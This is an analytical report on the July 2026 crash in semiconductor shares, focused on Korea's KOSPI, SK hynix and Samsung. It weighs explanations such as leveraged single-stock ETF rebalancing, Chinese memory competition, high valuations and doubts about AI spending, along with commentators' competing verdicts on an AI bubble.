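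The effect does exist in some markets. Braun and Larrain (2009), in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, studied 254 offerings in 22 emerging markets. In the month of an offering, shares that tended to move with those of the new company fell relative to others, and they fell more when the offering was large. The effect was also stronger in markets with weaker links to foreign capital, which would make it smaller in the United States. *Competitive Effects of IPOs* describes how a listing can also hurt the shares of existing companies because the new company may take their business. SpaceX rents out computing, so it might take customers from Oracle or Microsoft. Chipmakers don't face this threat because SpaceX is their customer.

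If SpaceX did draw money away from chip shares, those shares should have fallen relative to others around 12 June, trading records should show investors selling chipmakers to buy SpaceX, and profit forecasts for chipmakers should have stayed about the same. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 4.8 percent on 5 June, led by chip shares, and Boutle thought investors might already be raising cash. But the timing fits badly, because chip shares then recovered and set their record ten days after SpaceX began trading.

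The trading records are not much better. JPMorgan data showed hedge funds cutting their holdings of the largest technology companies just before the listing, but also stronger demand for chipmakers (Quartz, 2026). Small investors bought a net $369.8 million of SpaceX in its first three days, according to Oninvest, which is tiny beside Nvidia's $900 billion loss. In the week of 22 June, just as chip shares peaked, South Korean small investors were moving money from SpaceX back into chips. *Retail investors dump SpaceX, pour back into semiconductor shares* (Jung, 2026) reports that their top purchase among American-listed shares was a fund that aims for three times the daily return of a chip index.

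Absorption may help to explain the bad day on 5 June and the weakness of the Magnificent Seven. It explains the July fall in chip shares poorly, unless investors were selling ahead of further share sales. SpaceX had offered only about 4 percent of its stock, and Goldman Sachs expected later sales by insiders at SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to put roughly $1 trillion of shares on the market by 2027. The idea still had supporters in August, including the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky, who thought the SpaceX offering might have been the turning point, according to Axios' *SpaceX is testing market gravity* (2026).

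Rapley put more weight on the American government's decision, on the day of the offering, to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The government later lifted the controls, but Rapley argued that foreign customers had seen how easily they could lose access and had begun trying Chinese models, while companies facing higher bills for tokens were switching to save money. If that continued, American developers would earn less than investors expected. This is a better argument about a bubble than the one about SpaceX, because it concerns future profits. Gordon reported that in mid-July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose between developers' models, were all Chinese, which gives the argument some support. But OpenRouter's users shop around, so the ranking may be a poor guide to what large companies with long contracts are doing.

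Rapley left open whether the bubble had burst. He wrote "if the AI bubble has truly burst" and ended by saying that the watch had begun.

### MacroBusiness calls it

MacroBusiness, an Australian site that covers economics and markets, was less careful. On 17 July it published a post headlined "AI bubble pops". David Llewellyn-Smith, who wrote it, is the site's founding publisher and editor, a former gold trader, and chief strategist at MB Fund and MB Super. He helps invest other people's money in the markets he writes about, so he is not a detached observer, though that is no reason to dismiss his verdict.

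The analysis in MacroBusiness' *AI bubble pops* (2026) came from TME rather than Llewellyn-Smith. The article opens with "TME with the charts", followed by a short passage and a chart before the paywall. TME is almost certainly The Market Ear, a market commentary service. The chart comes from a server that appears to belong to the financial site ZeroHedge, and a list of links on TagTeam (2026) shows The Market Ear as a section of ZeroHedge. Llewellyn-Smith relied on TME again for *Put a cork in the AI bubble. It's done* (2026) at the end of July and *The bubble reflates* (2026) in August.

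The passage describes a "technical correction". Chip shares had fallen 16 percent from their June high, price patterns had worsened, volatility had "exploded" and positioning was still crowded. But several indicators "still argue the cycle may have further to run", meaning, in context, that the rise might resume. The 16 percent figure was slightly out of date when the post appeared. The chip fund's later figures imply a fall of about 19 percent at the close on 16 July.

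Llewellyn-Smith's headline announced the end of a bubble in AI, which goes well beyond the TME passage. TME wrote that chip shares had fallen a lot and left open whether they would recover. The free text contains nothing about profits, customers or what the shares were worth, and the word "bubble" appears only in the headline.

### What the technical signs can predict

Volatility measures how much a price moves, in either direction. Periods of large daily moves tend to persist, so a jump in volatility is a fairly good forecast of more large moves, but not of their direction. Higher volatility also makes a large fall less surprising. If chip shares typically move 3 percent a day and each day's move is independent of the last, the typical move over *n* days is 3 percent times the square root of *n*, or about 12 percent over the 17 trading days from 22 June to 16 July. A fall of 16 percent is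 then somewhat larger than usual, but not extraordinary. A jump in volatility still has some value as a warning, since it was among the signs that set crashes apart in Greenwood and colleagues' study.

Crowded positioning means that many investors hold the same shares, often with borrowed money. Suppose an investor puts in $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of chip shares. If the shares fall 16 percent, they are worth $168 and the investor's own stake is $68. To get back to borrowing one dollar for each dollar of their own, the investor must sell $32 of shares, almost a fifth of what remains. If thousands of people do this at once, the price drops again and they have to sell more. Crowding can therefore show how bad a fall might get, but not when it will start, because a popular share can stay popular for years.

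The 10 and 20 percent thresholds matter mainly if traders act on them, since nothing changes at a chipmaker when its shares cross one. Michael Field, a strategist at Morningstar, said that entering a bear market "could cause further selling". It was unclear whether chip shares had entered one. On 17 July the iShares fund was down 20 percent, Morningstar had the Philadelphia index down 19 percent, and Morningstar's own worldwide chip index had lost just over 12 percent since 22 June.

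Greenwood and colleagues' sample of American booms gives a rough estimate of how often a crash follows a 20 percent fall. Of the 31 industries that fell more than 20 percent, 21 (68 percent) went on to crash, compared with 53 percent of all the booms. The chip index had doubled in six months, so it resembles the booms in that sample. By those odds, Llewellyn-Smith's headline had a better than even chance of coming true.

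## The crash in chip shares in late July

American chip shares rose slightly in the week after MacroBusiness announced that the AI bubble had popped. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had lost 18.2 percent in July by the close on 17 July. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) puts its loss for the month at 17 percent a week later. Korean shares were more volatile. Headlines listed beside 每日经济新闻's *韩国综合股价指数下跌8%* (2026) show the KOSPI down 4.4 percent at one point on 20 July and 4 percent on 24 July. Even so, the index closed at 6,755.75 on Monday 27 July, 26 percent below its June peak but close to its level ten days earlier, before losing another 16 percent over the next two days.

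### Alphabet spends more and its shares fall

The first bad news came from Alphabet, a major buyer of chips. After trading ended on 22 July, it raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Demand was still strong. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that Google Cloud's year-on-year revenue growth had risen from 63 percent in the previous quarter to 82 percent, and that its backlog had grown from $460 billion to $514 billion. Developers and businesses were sending about 22 billion tokens a minute through Google's models, up from 16 billion three months earlier, and the company still could not supply everything customers wanted.

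Bordoloi had based his May column on figures like these, which had since improved. Alphabet's shares fell 7.13 percent the next day, to $317.69, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026).

Investors objected to the cost. Alphabet's free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, and Alphabet had already announced an $80 billion share sale in June. Jason Lemire of the investment firm Bold Wealth Partners told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors used to welcome higher capital expenditure, but "now it is the less the better".

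An index of the Magnificent Seven fell 4.8 percent on 23 July. A Bloomberg headline put the one-day loss at $797 billion. It was the group's worst day since the tariff panic of April 2025, as Hedgeweek also reported. Fox Business' *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* gives Bloomberg's one-day figure as about $787 billion and puts the loss since the group's record in late May at about $2 trillion, or 11 percent.

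Some of that loss had little to do with data centers. Tesla's profit missed forecasts, and its shares fell more than 19 percent in five trading days. Apple, which has avoided large AI investments, was up 15 percent for the month. Nvidia rose about 1.9 percent over the same five days, which makes sense if investors thought Alphabet was spending too much, since some of that money goes to Nvidia. Doubts about AI spending hurt chipmakers only if customers eventually cut back. Analysts instead expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to increase their combined investment by 31 percent, from about $724 billion in 2026 to nearly $950 billion in 2027.

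### A Chinese memory maker goes public

ChangXin Memory Technologies, or CXMT, is China's main producer of DRAM, the working memory in computers and servers. It raised at least $8.6 billion before it began trading in Shanghai on 27 July, and its shares rose 466 percent that day, according to Newsday's *Asian shares slip and South Korea's Kospi index sinks 11%* (2026). The technology publication The Information also reported that China had begun mass-producing its own deep ultraviolet machines, which print circuits onto silicon. With money and domestic equipment, Chinese memory makers could build more factories and produce more DRAM, and DRAM prices fall quickly when supply exceeds demand.

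The worry is reasonable, but CXMT's share sale raised a modest sum, little more than a quarter of the at least $31 billion that SK hynix alone planned to invest in 2026. The 466 percent jump in CXMT's shares enriched the people who had bought at the offer price but gave the company no extra cash. If anything, it suggests that investors in Shanghai were eager to own a memory maker, so it is hard to read as a sign that the memory boom was over.

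Trading in New York that day doesn't fit the story very well either. The Philadelphia index fell 2.23 percent. Micron, which competes directly with CXMT, lost 2.3 percent, less than Nvidia and AMD, which design processors and each lost about 5 percent.

### Tuesday 28 July in Seoul

The KOSPI opened 5.26 percent lower, at 6,400.27. At 9:06 a.m. the exchange triggered a "sidecar", which suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes. It was the year's 22nd sidecar, according to Lee's *'Black Tuesday'* (2026). At 10:14, with the index down more than 8 percent, a circuit breaker stopped all trading in KOSPI shares for 20 minutes. 陈 and 蓝 counted it as the eighth such halt of 2026.

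Selling resumed after the break. The index dipped below 6,000 in the afternoon and closed at 6,023.66, down 732.09 points, or 10.84 percent. The fall on 23 June was larger in points but smaller in percentage terms, at 9.99 percent.

SK hynix lost 14.65 percent and Samsung 13.39 percent. Together they made up more than 40 percent of the index and accounted for a little over half of its fall. The remaining companies must have lost roughly 8 percent on average, and the Kosdaq, an index of smaller Korean companies, fell 7.72 percent. Korea's crash was therefore much broader, on the breadth test, than any fall in the United States that month.

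Foreign investors sold a net 4.98 trillion won ($3.41 billion) of shares. Individuals bought a net 4.32 trillion won and institutions 638.7 billion won. The won nevertheless strengthened slightly against the dollar that day and the next. It would probably have weakened if foreigners had been taking their money out of South Korea altogether.

### Wednesday 29 July and SK hynix's record quarter

SK hynix published its results shortly before the market opened on Wednesday, so they cannot explain Tuesday's crash. SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 79.3 trillion won, up 257 percent in a year, and an operating profit of 60.5 trillion won, up 557 percent. Operating profit was 76 percent of revenue, compared with 41 percent a year earlier. Net profit was higher than revenue, at 93.9 trillion won, because it includes gains from outside the chip business, so operating profit is the more useful measure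 of how that business performed.

How far SK hynix's results fell short depends on whose forecasts one uses. Revenue and operating profit were each more than 5 percent below the average forecast compiled by the Korean data firm FnGuide, according to *SK hynix Reports Record-High 2Q Operating Profit of 60.5 Trillion Won* (Choi, 2026). *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026) put the revenue shortfall at only 0.8 percent, using forecasts from the data service Visible Alpha.

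Their breakdown by product is more informative than either total:

| Product | Second-quarter revenue | Compared with Visible Alpha forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | 9.4 trillion won | Roughly in line; prices 6.1% higher, shipments 7.4% lower |
| All DRAM, including high-bandwidth memory | 58.3 trillion won | 6.8% lower |
| NAND (chips for long-term storage) | 21 trillion won | 3.2% higher |

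Conventional DRAM was the main disappointment. Its revenue was 9.7 percent below forecasts even though shipments slightly exceeded them, so buyers must have paid less than analysts expected. That suggests supply is catching up with demand. High-bandwidth memory, the product most closely tied to AI processors, had low shipments at high prices, which usually points to a shortage. It brought in only about 12 percent of SK hynix's revenue, although AI servers also use a lot of conventional DRAM and storage.

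Investors seemed to take the results well at first. The KOSPI opened 1.09 percent higher and reached 6,228.52, a gain of 3.4 percent, before falling. The Korea Times' *Seoul shares turn lower late Wednesday morning on tech losses* (2026) reported that the index was down 6.24 percent by 11:20 a.m. The circuit breaker stopped trading again at 12:32 p.m., and the index sank into the 5,200s before recovering to close at 5,663.24, down 5.98 percent.

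Several analysts blamed SK hynix's conference call. The company raised its planned investment for 2026 to nearly 50 trillion won and said little about returning cash to shareholders, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean stocks tumble a second day, sparking trading suspension* (2026). It had signed long-term agreements with about ten customers. These run for five years by default, but their prices move with the market, an analyst at Daishin Securities told inews24 (*"아침·저녁 폭락" 전세계 반도체株 '아우성'…中만 웃었다*, 2026). The agreements therefore give SK hynix some assurance about sales volume but much less about earnings.

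Analysts' forecasts changed very little compared with the fall in the share price. By early August, analysts had raised their 2026 revenue forecasts by 0.7 percent from before the results and cut their third-quarter forecasts by 2.1 percent. A company's value also depends on many later years, and rising investment in memory factories is a reason to worry about those.

On Wednesday, individual investors sold a net 2.93 trillion won of shares, after buying 4.32 trillion won the day before. Foreigners sold only 764.4 billion won, and institutions bought 3.61 trillion won. These figures come from Lee (2026), *Seoul stocks plunge for 2nd day amid growing panic sell-off*. Some of the individuals' selling was probably forced, because many had bought with loans from their brokers, and forced sales often come a day or more after the fall that triggers them.

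### How much the KOSPI lost in two days

Reports disagree about the size of the fall. The Straits Times, relaying Bloomberg, put the two-day loss at more than 18 percent, and Free Press Journal's *South Korea's KOSPI Extends Crash, Falls 10% After SK Hynix Earnings Miss* put it at over 21 percent. Both used prices from the middle of Wednesday's session. Measured from close to close, the loss was 16.2 percent:

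1 − 5,663.24 ÷ 6,755.75 = 0.162

Adding the two daily percentages gives 16.8, which is slightly too much because Wednesday's fall started from a lower base.

| Close | KOSPI | Below 22 June close | SK hynix, won | Samsung, won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July | 6,755.75 | 26% | about 1,816,000 | about 254,000 |
| 28 July | 6,023.66 | 34% | 1,550,000 | 220,000 |
| 29 July | 5,663.24 | 38% | 1,401,000 | 208,500 |
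| Two-day change | −16.2% | – | −22.9% | −17.9% |

The inews24 article gives SK hynix's loss on 28 July as 24.65 percent, almost certainly a misprint for 14.65. A 24.65 percent fall would have left the shares at about 1,368,000 won, so they could not have dropped another 9.61 percent the next day and closed at 1,401,000, as the same article reports. Lee's Black Tuesday report contains a smaller error. It gives Samsung's close on 28 July as 222,000 won, but the next day's fall of 5.23 percent to 208,500 implies 220,000.

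By Wednesday's close the KOSPI was 37.9 percent below its highest close and 39.7 percent below its intraday peak. Both falls were just short of the 40 percent that Greenwood and colleagues count as a crash. SK hynix shares had already passed that threshold, having lost at least 44 percent since 17 June, when they cost more than 2.5 million won.

### The spread abroad

Memory makers fell hardest outside Korea too. Kioxia, the Japanese storage-chip maker, lost about 18 percent on Tuesday and 13.85 percent on Wednesday, for a total loss of roughly 30 percent, which was larger than SK hynix's. The Nikkei fell 3.95 percent on Tuesday to its lowest close in about two months, then another 2.81 percent the next day. Taiwan's main index lost more than 4 percent on each day.

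In New York, the Philadelphia chip index fell 4.49 percent on 28 July, its fourth straight loss, leaving it down about 22 percent for the month. Micron lost 8.9 percent, AMD 8.2 percent, Marvell 7.8 percent and Intel 5.9 percent. Yet the S&P 500 rose 0.21 percent that day, and the Nasdaq Composite fell only 0.22 percent.

The selling hit Chinese shares as well as Korean ones. On Tuesday the ChiNext, an index of Chinese growth companies, dropped more than 7 percent as investors sold shares in makers of computing hardware, though CXMT rose 12.66 percent on Wednesday. Investors who expected Chinese chips to take over the market had no obvious reason to sell Chinese hardware makers, so the ChiNext's fall looks more like a retreat from AI hardware in general.

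### How leveraged ETFs amplify a fall

Seoul's losses were much larger than New York's, and many analysts blamed leveraged ETFs tied to a single Korean share. The first of these had started trading on 27 May, less than a month before the peak. Fourteen of the funds aimed to deliver twice the daily return of either Samsung or SK hynix. On 7 July, when both shares fell about 10 percent, all fourteen lost between 18 and 22 percent, according to 김 (2026), in *코스피 끌어내리는 '단일종목 레버리지 ETF'...하루에만 20% 폭락*.

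A fund that aims to double a share's daily return holds 200 of exposure to the share for every 100 of assets, through borrowing or derivatives. If the share falls 14.65 percent, as SK hynix did on 28 July, the exposure shrinks to 170.7 and the fund's assets fall by 29.3 to 70.7. Twice 70.7 is 141.4, so the fund must sell about 29 of exposure to return to double its assets for the next day.

In general, a fund with assets *A* that aims at *L* times the daily return *r* must trade:

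trade = *L* × (*L* − 1) × *A* × *r*

A negative result means the fund sells. With *L* = 2, it sells twice its assets times the percentage fall, and after a rise it buys by the same rule. An inverse fund, which aims for the opposite of the daily return, has *L* = −1, so *L* × (*L* − 1) is also 2. It therefore sells after a fall too, which adds to the leveraged fund's selling instead of offsetting it.

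The investor with a margin loan in the earlier example faced the same arithmetic but might be able to wait or add cash. A leveraged ETF has to adjust its exposure every day, usually near the end of trading. Other traders know this, so they can sell before it does and buy back from the fund at a lower price.

Frequent swings also hurt investors in these funds. If a share falls 10 percent and then rises 11.1 percent, it returns to its starting price, but a fund that doubles each move loses 20 percent, gains 22.2 percent and ends 2.2 percent down. Between 16 June and 16 July, SK hynix fell 19.49 percent, and the largest fund that doubled SK hynix's moves fell 45.60 percent, according to 김 (2026), in *반토막 난 '삼전닉스' 레버리지⋯한 달간 7兆 흡수*.

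### Were the funds large enough to matter?

*Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea* (2026), citing a Korea Herald report, puts the funds' combined assets at 9.92 trillion won, down from a peak of 17.6 trillion. If the funds held about 10 trillion won at the start of 28 July and the shares fell 14 percent, the formula gives forced sales of about 2.8 trillion won. If the 9.92 trillion already reflects that day's losses, the figure is closer to 4 trillion. Foreigners sold a net 4.98 trillion won, so the funds' sales were large enough to move prices.

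That estimate ignores new money. When savers put one won into a fund that doubles returns, the fund must add two won of exposure. Leveraged and inverse funds on the two shares took in 7.3 trillion won between 16 June and 15 July, mostly from individuals who kept buying as prices fell. Nearly all of it went into the leveraged funds, which would have had to add more than 14 trillion won of exposure. Rebalancing over the same month would have made them sell about 6 or 7 trillion won. The funds probably magnified the daily swings while supporting the prices of both shares over the month. If so, the danger was that savers would stop buying. On 29 July, individuals became net sellers of Korean shares.

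The timing of the falls also limits how much of them the funds could have caused. On 28 July the KOSPI had lost more than 8 percent by 10:14 a.m., long before most rebalancing. On 29 July it rose from its low before the close, when the funds should have been selling. Traders who anticipated the funds' selling could have sold earlier in the day, but the index can't show whether they did. Kioxia, which the Korean funds don't hold, fell further than SK hynix over the two days.

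최 (2026), in *오르면 반도체, 내리면 중동 탓"…그런데 왜 본주보다 ETF가 더 거래될까 [증시는 왜]* reported that NH Investment & Securities, a Korean broker, had concluded that the market's volatility increased further after the funds launched. Volatility did increase, but this is weak evidence that the funds caused it, because they launched just before shares across the whole industry peaked. The funds explain some of the gap between Seoul and New York well, but they are a poor explanation for the worldwide fall in chip shares.

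### What the regulators did

In mid-July, before the crash, Korean regulators announced that investors would need a cash deposit of 30 million won (about $20,000) to trade these funds, up from 10 million. They also lengthened the compulsory training from two hours to three, required investors to trade in lots of 20 shares and suspended new listings until the market calmed down. On 21 July Bae Jae-kyu, the head of Korea Investment Management, urged investors to "pull out of" the funds (Park, 2026, *Asset manager's rare warning reaffirms risks of single-stock leveraged ETFs*).

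The regulators first set 5 August as the start date for the new deposit, but it took effect on 31 July. On the day of the crash, Lee Eog-weon, chairman of the Financial Services Commission, also suggested a limit of 20 percent of a person's investments. Experts doubted that such measures would calm the market, according to *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (Lee, 2026), published on 30 July.

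The deposit rule drove traders away. *하루 11조→9000억…한 달만에 삼전닉스 레버리지 거래 91% 급감* (송, 2026) found that daily trading in the funds fell from more than 11 trillion won to under 900 billion within a month, after regulators also began requiring practice trades. Smaller funds have less to sell after a bad day, but shrinking them quickly also forces them to sell. In July some observers expected the funds' value to fall from about 12 trillion won to 4–5 trillion. If that had happened entirely through withdrawals, the funds would have had to sell 14–16 trillion won of exposure, several times what rebalancing required on 28 July.

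### Which causes would mean a burst AI bubble

Analysts offered five main explanations for the crash, and they have very different implications for AI.

| Proposed cause | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Doubts about AI spending | A burst AI bubble, if customers then cut their orders |
| Chinese competition in memory | Lower profits for Korean, Japanese and American memory makers |
| High valuations | A burst bubble in memory shares, and perhaps in AI shares generally |
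| Forced selling | A temporary fall, unless something else keeps prices down |
| Oil and war | A general fall in shares, with little bearing on AI |

Oil is the easiest possible cause to test. ABC News' *South Korea's Kospi index sinks more than 9% on heavy selling* (2026) reported that crude prices were falling on 28 July because the United States and Iran had gone a third day without attacks. Fighting and the seizure of oil tankers pushed prices up again on 29 July. The war may have added to the losses on 29 July, but it is a bad explanation for the larger fall the day before.

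Chinese competition fits the pattern of losses better. SK hynix, Samsung, Kioxia and Micron all suffered badly, and SK hynix's shortfall was in conventional DRAM, the market that CXMT serves. If Chinese factories push memory prices down, that would hurt memory makers but could help the rest of the AI industry, because cheaper memory would lower the cost of a data center and ease the strain on Alphabet's cash flow. Jing Jie Yu, an analyst at Morningstar, thought the fear of Chinese equipment was overdone.

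The argument about valuations is harder to settle because the shares looked cheap. Van Doorn had found Micron and Sandisk trading at around six times expected profits in mid-July. But Lemire said of memory makers' profit margins that "it is impossible to maintain those over a long timeframe". If a company with a 76 percent operating margin loses a third of its revenue and its margin returns to 41 percent, SK hynix's level a year earlier, its operating profit falls by about 64 percent. At an unchanged share price, a multiple of six times profits then becomes about 17. Memory shares could therefore have been far too expensive even if AI companies kept buying more memory every year. This explanation fits Microsoft and Meta less well, since both traded well below their ten-year average multiples.

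Only doubts about AI spending lead directly to the conclusion that an AI bubble had burst. The best evidence that such doubts drove the crash is the fall in the shares of Alphabet on 23 July, Nvidia and AMD on 27 July, and Chinese hardware makers on 28 July. Competition in memory cannot explain any of these falls. The evidence against this explanation is that AI spending was still rising and that both Alphabet and SK hynix reported a shortage. Kim (2026) reports that Samsung's shares fell even though the company announced a record operating profit of 89.5 trillion won on 30 July. Microsoft and Meta were due to provide the next evidence about customers' spending when they reported results after trading ended in New York on 29 July, which was early on 30 July in Seoul.

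## Opposite verdicts on the same fall, 29 to 31 July

Seoul's KOSPI index ended trading on 29 July at 38 percent below its highest close. A Bloomberg column that day was headlined "Dramatic Reversal in the AI Trade Looks Overdone". The Russian technology site 3DNews relayed the column and said it was too early to speak of a crash. On 30 July MacroBusiness took the opposite view in "Put a cork in the AI bubble. It's done".

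MacroBusiness and Bloomberg agreed on most of the facts, and both described investors getting out of crowded positions in chip shares. MacroBusiness saw this as the end of a bubble, while Bloomberg saw it as overdue trimming that had gone too far.

### A bubble in the chips

MacroBusiness had been building up to its verdict since earlier in July, when *Goodbye AI* (Llewellyn-Smith, 2026) used a passage from The Market Ear (TME) arguing that borrowing and positioning had driven the rise in Korea and were now speeding up the fall. In the text used in the 30 July post, TME went further, arguing that valuations had compressed, investors had unwound their borrowing, and momentum had collapsed. Momentum is the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising, and many funds trade on it by buying recent winners and betting against recent losers.

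Above this text, Llewellyn-Smith made a claim that was not in his 17 July post: "The bubble was always in the chips, not in the hyperscalers buying them."

Chipmakers' sales are their customers' spending, so it is not obvious how chipmakers could be wildly overpriced if their customers are not. If hyperscalers are going to earn back what they spend, they will probably keep ordering chips. A bubble confined to chips must then depend mostly on the price of each chip rather than the number sold.

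This is plausible for memory. An Asia Times article about South Korea's AI boom turning to bust points out that memory is normally a poor business, with near-interchangeable products, brutal competition and very expensive factories. AI data centers then created a surge in demand that only a few companies were large enough to meet. If new factories end the shortage, memory shares could collapse even while AI does very well, and it would be wrong to call that the bursting of an AI bubble.

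### The Bloomberg argument

JRJ's *AI拥挤交易迎来大清算* (2026), published by a Chinese financial site on 29 July, appears to translate the same Bloomberg column. It includes the same comparison of two UBS baskets and quotes Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm. The latest selling looks "premature" in the Chinese version, while the English headline uses "overdone".

"Overdone" means that prices have fallen below what the shares are worth, while "premature" allows that the sellers' fears may come true later. 3DNews said it was too early to speak of a crash, which is a claim about what to call the fall. That claim is the hardest of the three to defend, because SK hynix shares had already passed the 40 percent threshold.

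The column's main argument was that money had moved within the stock market. Arjun Goyal and Vittoria Volta, strategists at Bank of America, noted that health care and financial shares had done much better than technology. They also noted that correlation, a measure of how closely shares move together, was very low. In a panic, investors sell nearly everything, so correlation jumps. In July, Apple rose while Alphabet and Nvidia fell.

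That is good evidence against a general panic but much weaker evidence against a burst bubble, because the dot-com crash also looked like a rotation in its first year.

As a second argument, the column suggested that the bottom might be near because momentum, which had been one of the most crowded trades, had given back all its gains since February. Brian Garrett of Goldman Sachs thought the momentum collapse was in its second half, and his team considered it reasonable to buy more. But returning to its February level does not in itself stop a price from falling. The argument is stronger when applied to sellers, because a fund that has already cut its holdings by half has less left to sell. Outsiders can only estimate how many such funds there are and how much more they intend to sell.

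Others had made the same call too soon. Bilanz's *Diese KI-Aktien könnten für Anlegerinnen und Anleger jetzt interessant sein* (2026) reported on 21 July that a UBS trading team thought the fall in momentum shares might be nearly over. A week later the KOSPI lost 16 percent in two days. According to Hedgeweek, Romano, also of UBS, had expected the low by the end of July at the latest, which was nearly right for Korea.

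The column also argued that investors had overreacted to news that Chinese companies were making deep ultraviolet machines. Wakasugi estimated that this competition threatened about 20 percent of sales and operating profit at the machine maker ASML. The threat was distant, though, and China might need seven to ten years to close the technology gap completely.

Distance is less of a comfort than it seems. Take the earlier example of a share whose payouts grow by 5 percent a year and whose owners want a return of 8 percent. Payouts more than eight years away make up about 80 percent of its value:

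(1.05 ÷ 1.08)⁸ ≈ 0.80

Losing a fifth of those payouts would therefore cut the share's value by 16 percent, compared with 20 percent if the loss started immediately. Anyone who thinks ASML's shares fell too far has to argue that the loss will probably be smaller or never happen.

### The 42-point gap

UBS tracks one basket of shares tied to AI spending, including chipmakers, and another of companies that investors think AI could harm. In July the first basket did worse than the second by a record 42 percentage points. The AI basket itself may have fallen by less than that, for example by 22 percent while the other gained 20 percent.

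The second combination is probably closer. The Philadelphia index was down about 22 percent for the month by 28 July, and a separate UBS basket of software shares had gained roughly 20 percent since the end of June, according to Hedgeweek. These figures cover different baskets, but they suggest that much of the gap came from the threatened companies' recovery.

Bloomberg interpreted the gap as investors suddenly closing oversized positions after months in which the AI basket had done better. For example, a hedge fund might own $100 million of chip shares and have sold short $100 million of software shares, meaning it borrowed and sold them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. To close both bets, the fund must sell the chip shares and buy back the software shares. If many funds do this together, chip shares fall and software shares rise, even if every manager still thinks AI will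 transform the economy.

A loss of faith in AI would look very similar and produce just as wide a gap. If investors decided that AI was less useful than they had thought, chipmakers would be worth less, and software companies that no longer had to fear replacement would be worth more. So the size of the gap, even if it is a record, doesn't show whether the cause was a crowded trade or a burst AI bubble.

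Records of who was buying are more useful. UBS also lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, and its data suggested that much of the recent buying of banks, industrial companies and other cyclical shares came from funds closing short positions. This supports Bloomberg's interpretation, but the data covers only one bank's clients, and the shares were not mainly those of companies threatened by AI.

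### MSCI's case for positioning

MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026), published on 14 August, makes the most detailed case that positioning caused the fall. MSCI compiles share indexes and was promoting a new set that divides the AI industry into ten components. The table uses MSCI's figures for three of these components.

| Part of the AI industry | 1 January to 22 June | 22 June to 28 July | Implied change for the year to 28 July |
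|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | +106% | −20% | +65% |
| Data-center infrastructure | +92% | −15% | +63% |
| Software applications | lagged the other two | +11% | – |

MSCI took the gains in software as a sign that investors had not lost confidence in AI. But another MSCI article had described American software as "being repriced as AI's next casualty". If investors saw software companies as casualties of AI, the gains might just as easily mean that investors now expected less from AI.

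MSCI's analysis of which shares fell is stronger. It sorts shares by traits such as momentum and beta, a measure of how strongly a share moves with the market. Momentum best separated winners from losers during the fall. "Investment quality", which takes growth in capital expenditure into account, hardly changed. MSCI would have expected a clearer shift in that trait if investors had mainly been punishing companies that spent too much. It found similar patterns in the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, which also makes it harder to blame the whole fall on Korea's leveraged funds.

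MSCI then argued that worries about capital expenditure could not explain the fall, because the hardest-hit companies were not overspending. Hardware companies' sales had grown by about 35 percent in a year and their capital expenditure by only 13 percent. For data-center infrastructure, the figures were 30 and 3 percent. But hardware companies' sales are growing quickly because their customers are spending so much, so an investor who expects those customers to cut back has good reason to sell hardware shares. Cloud computing, which buys the hardware, was the only part of the industry where MSCI found capital expenditure clearly growing faster than revenue.

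Its valuation figures are more interesting than its conclusion from them. Before the fall, many of the shares that later dropped most were at or near their highest price in five years relative to book value (roughly, a company's assets minus its debts). Relative to expected profits, they were much closer to average. The two measures are connected:

price ÷ book value = (price ÷ profit) × (profit ÷ book value)

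A share can have an ordinary price relative to profits and a very high price relative to book value only if analysts expect unusually large profits from each dollar of book value. For example, if a company earns 40 percent a year on its book value and its shares trade at 12 times profit, they trade at 4.8 times book value. If the return drops to 15 percent and investors still pay 12 times profit, the price falls to 1.8 times book value, a loss of 62.5 percent.

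MSCI described the fall as a "valuation unwind" that left expected earnings growth largely intact. But the figures would look the same if analysts had mistaken memory makers' temporary profits for lasting ones, which is the most plausible version of Llewellyn-Smith's claim about chips.

### Other verdicts in late July

George Noble, managing partner of Noble Capital Advisors, expected a bust with worse consequences than the dot-com crash. HoweStreet's *AI Bust Fallout 'More Significant' Than Dot-Com* (2026), which the portfolio manager Danielle Park posted on 23 July, summarizes the view that current prices had a "historic take-back period" built in. It also compares the market with the late dot-com boom because so few shares had driven the rise to new highs.

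This forecast was based on high starting prices, so a rebound in August would not refute it. The July fall is some evidence against the part about concentration, though. If a few AI shares had been holding up the whole American market, their fall should have dragged it down, but the S&P 500 rose slightly on the day the KOSPI lost 11 percent.

Most of the banks and investment firms rejected the idea of a bust. Neuberger Berman's *CIO Weekly Perspectives* noted that chip shares had risen 94 percent in three months before falling roughly 18 percent, and attributed much of the fall to "profit-taking rather than conviction change". Even after the fall, the shares were about 59 percent above their March level, so many investors had profits to take.

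Profit-taking and forced selling are different explanations, although commentators often group both under positioning. An investor whose broker demands cash must sell at any price and may want to buy back later, while one who takes a profit has decided that the money is better somewhere else. If most of the July sellers were taking profits, the end of forced selling would not by itself bring them back.

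J.P. Morgan's argument was weaker because it rebutted a claim that hardly anyone had made. *Top Market Takeaways*, from the bank's consumer arm, Chase, argued that the market was "not suddenly concluding that AI has no economic value". But an invention can be very valuable while shares in the companies that supply it are overpriced, as buyers of telecom shares found out in 2000. UBS's chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, called a correction in AI shares healthy, according to wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Ausverkauf?* (2026).

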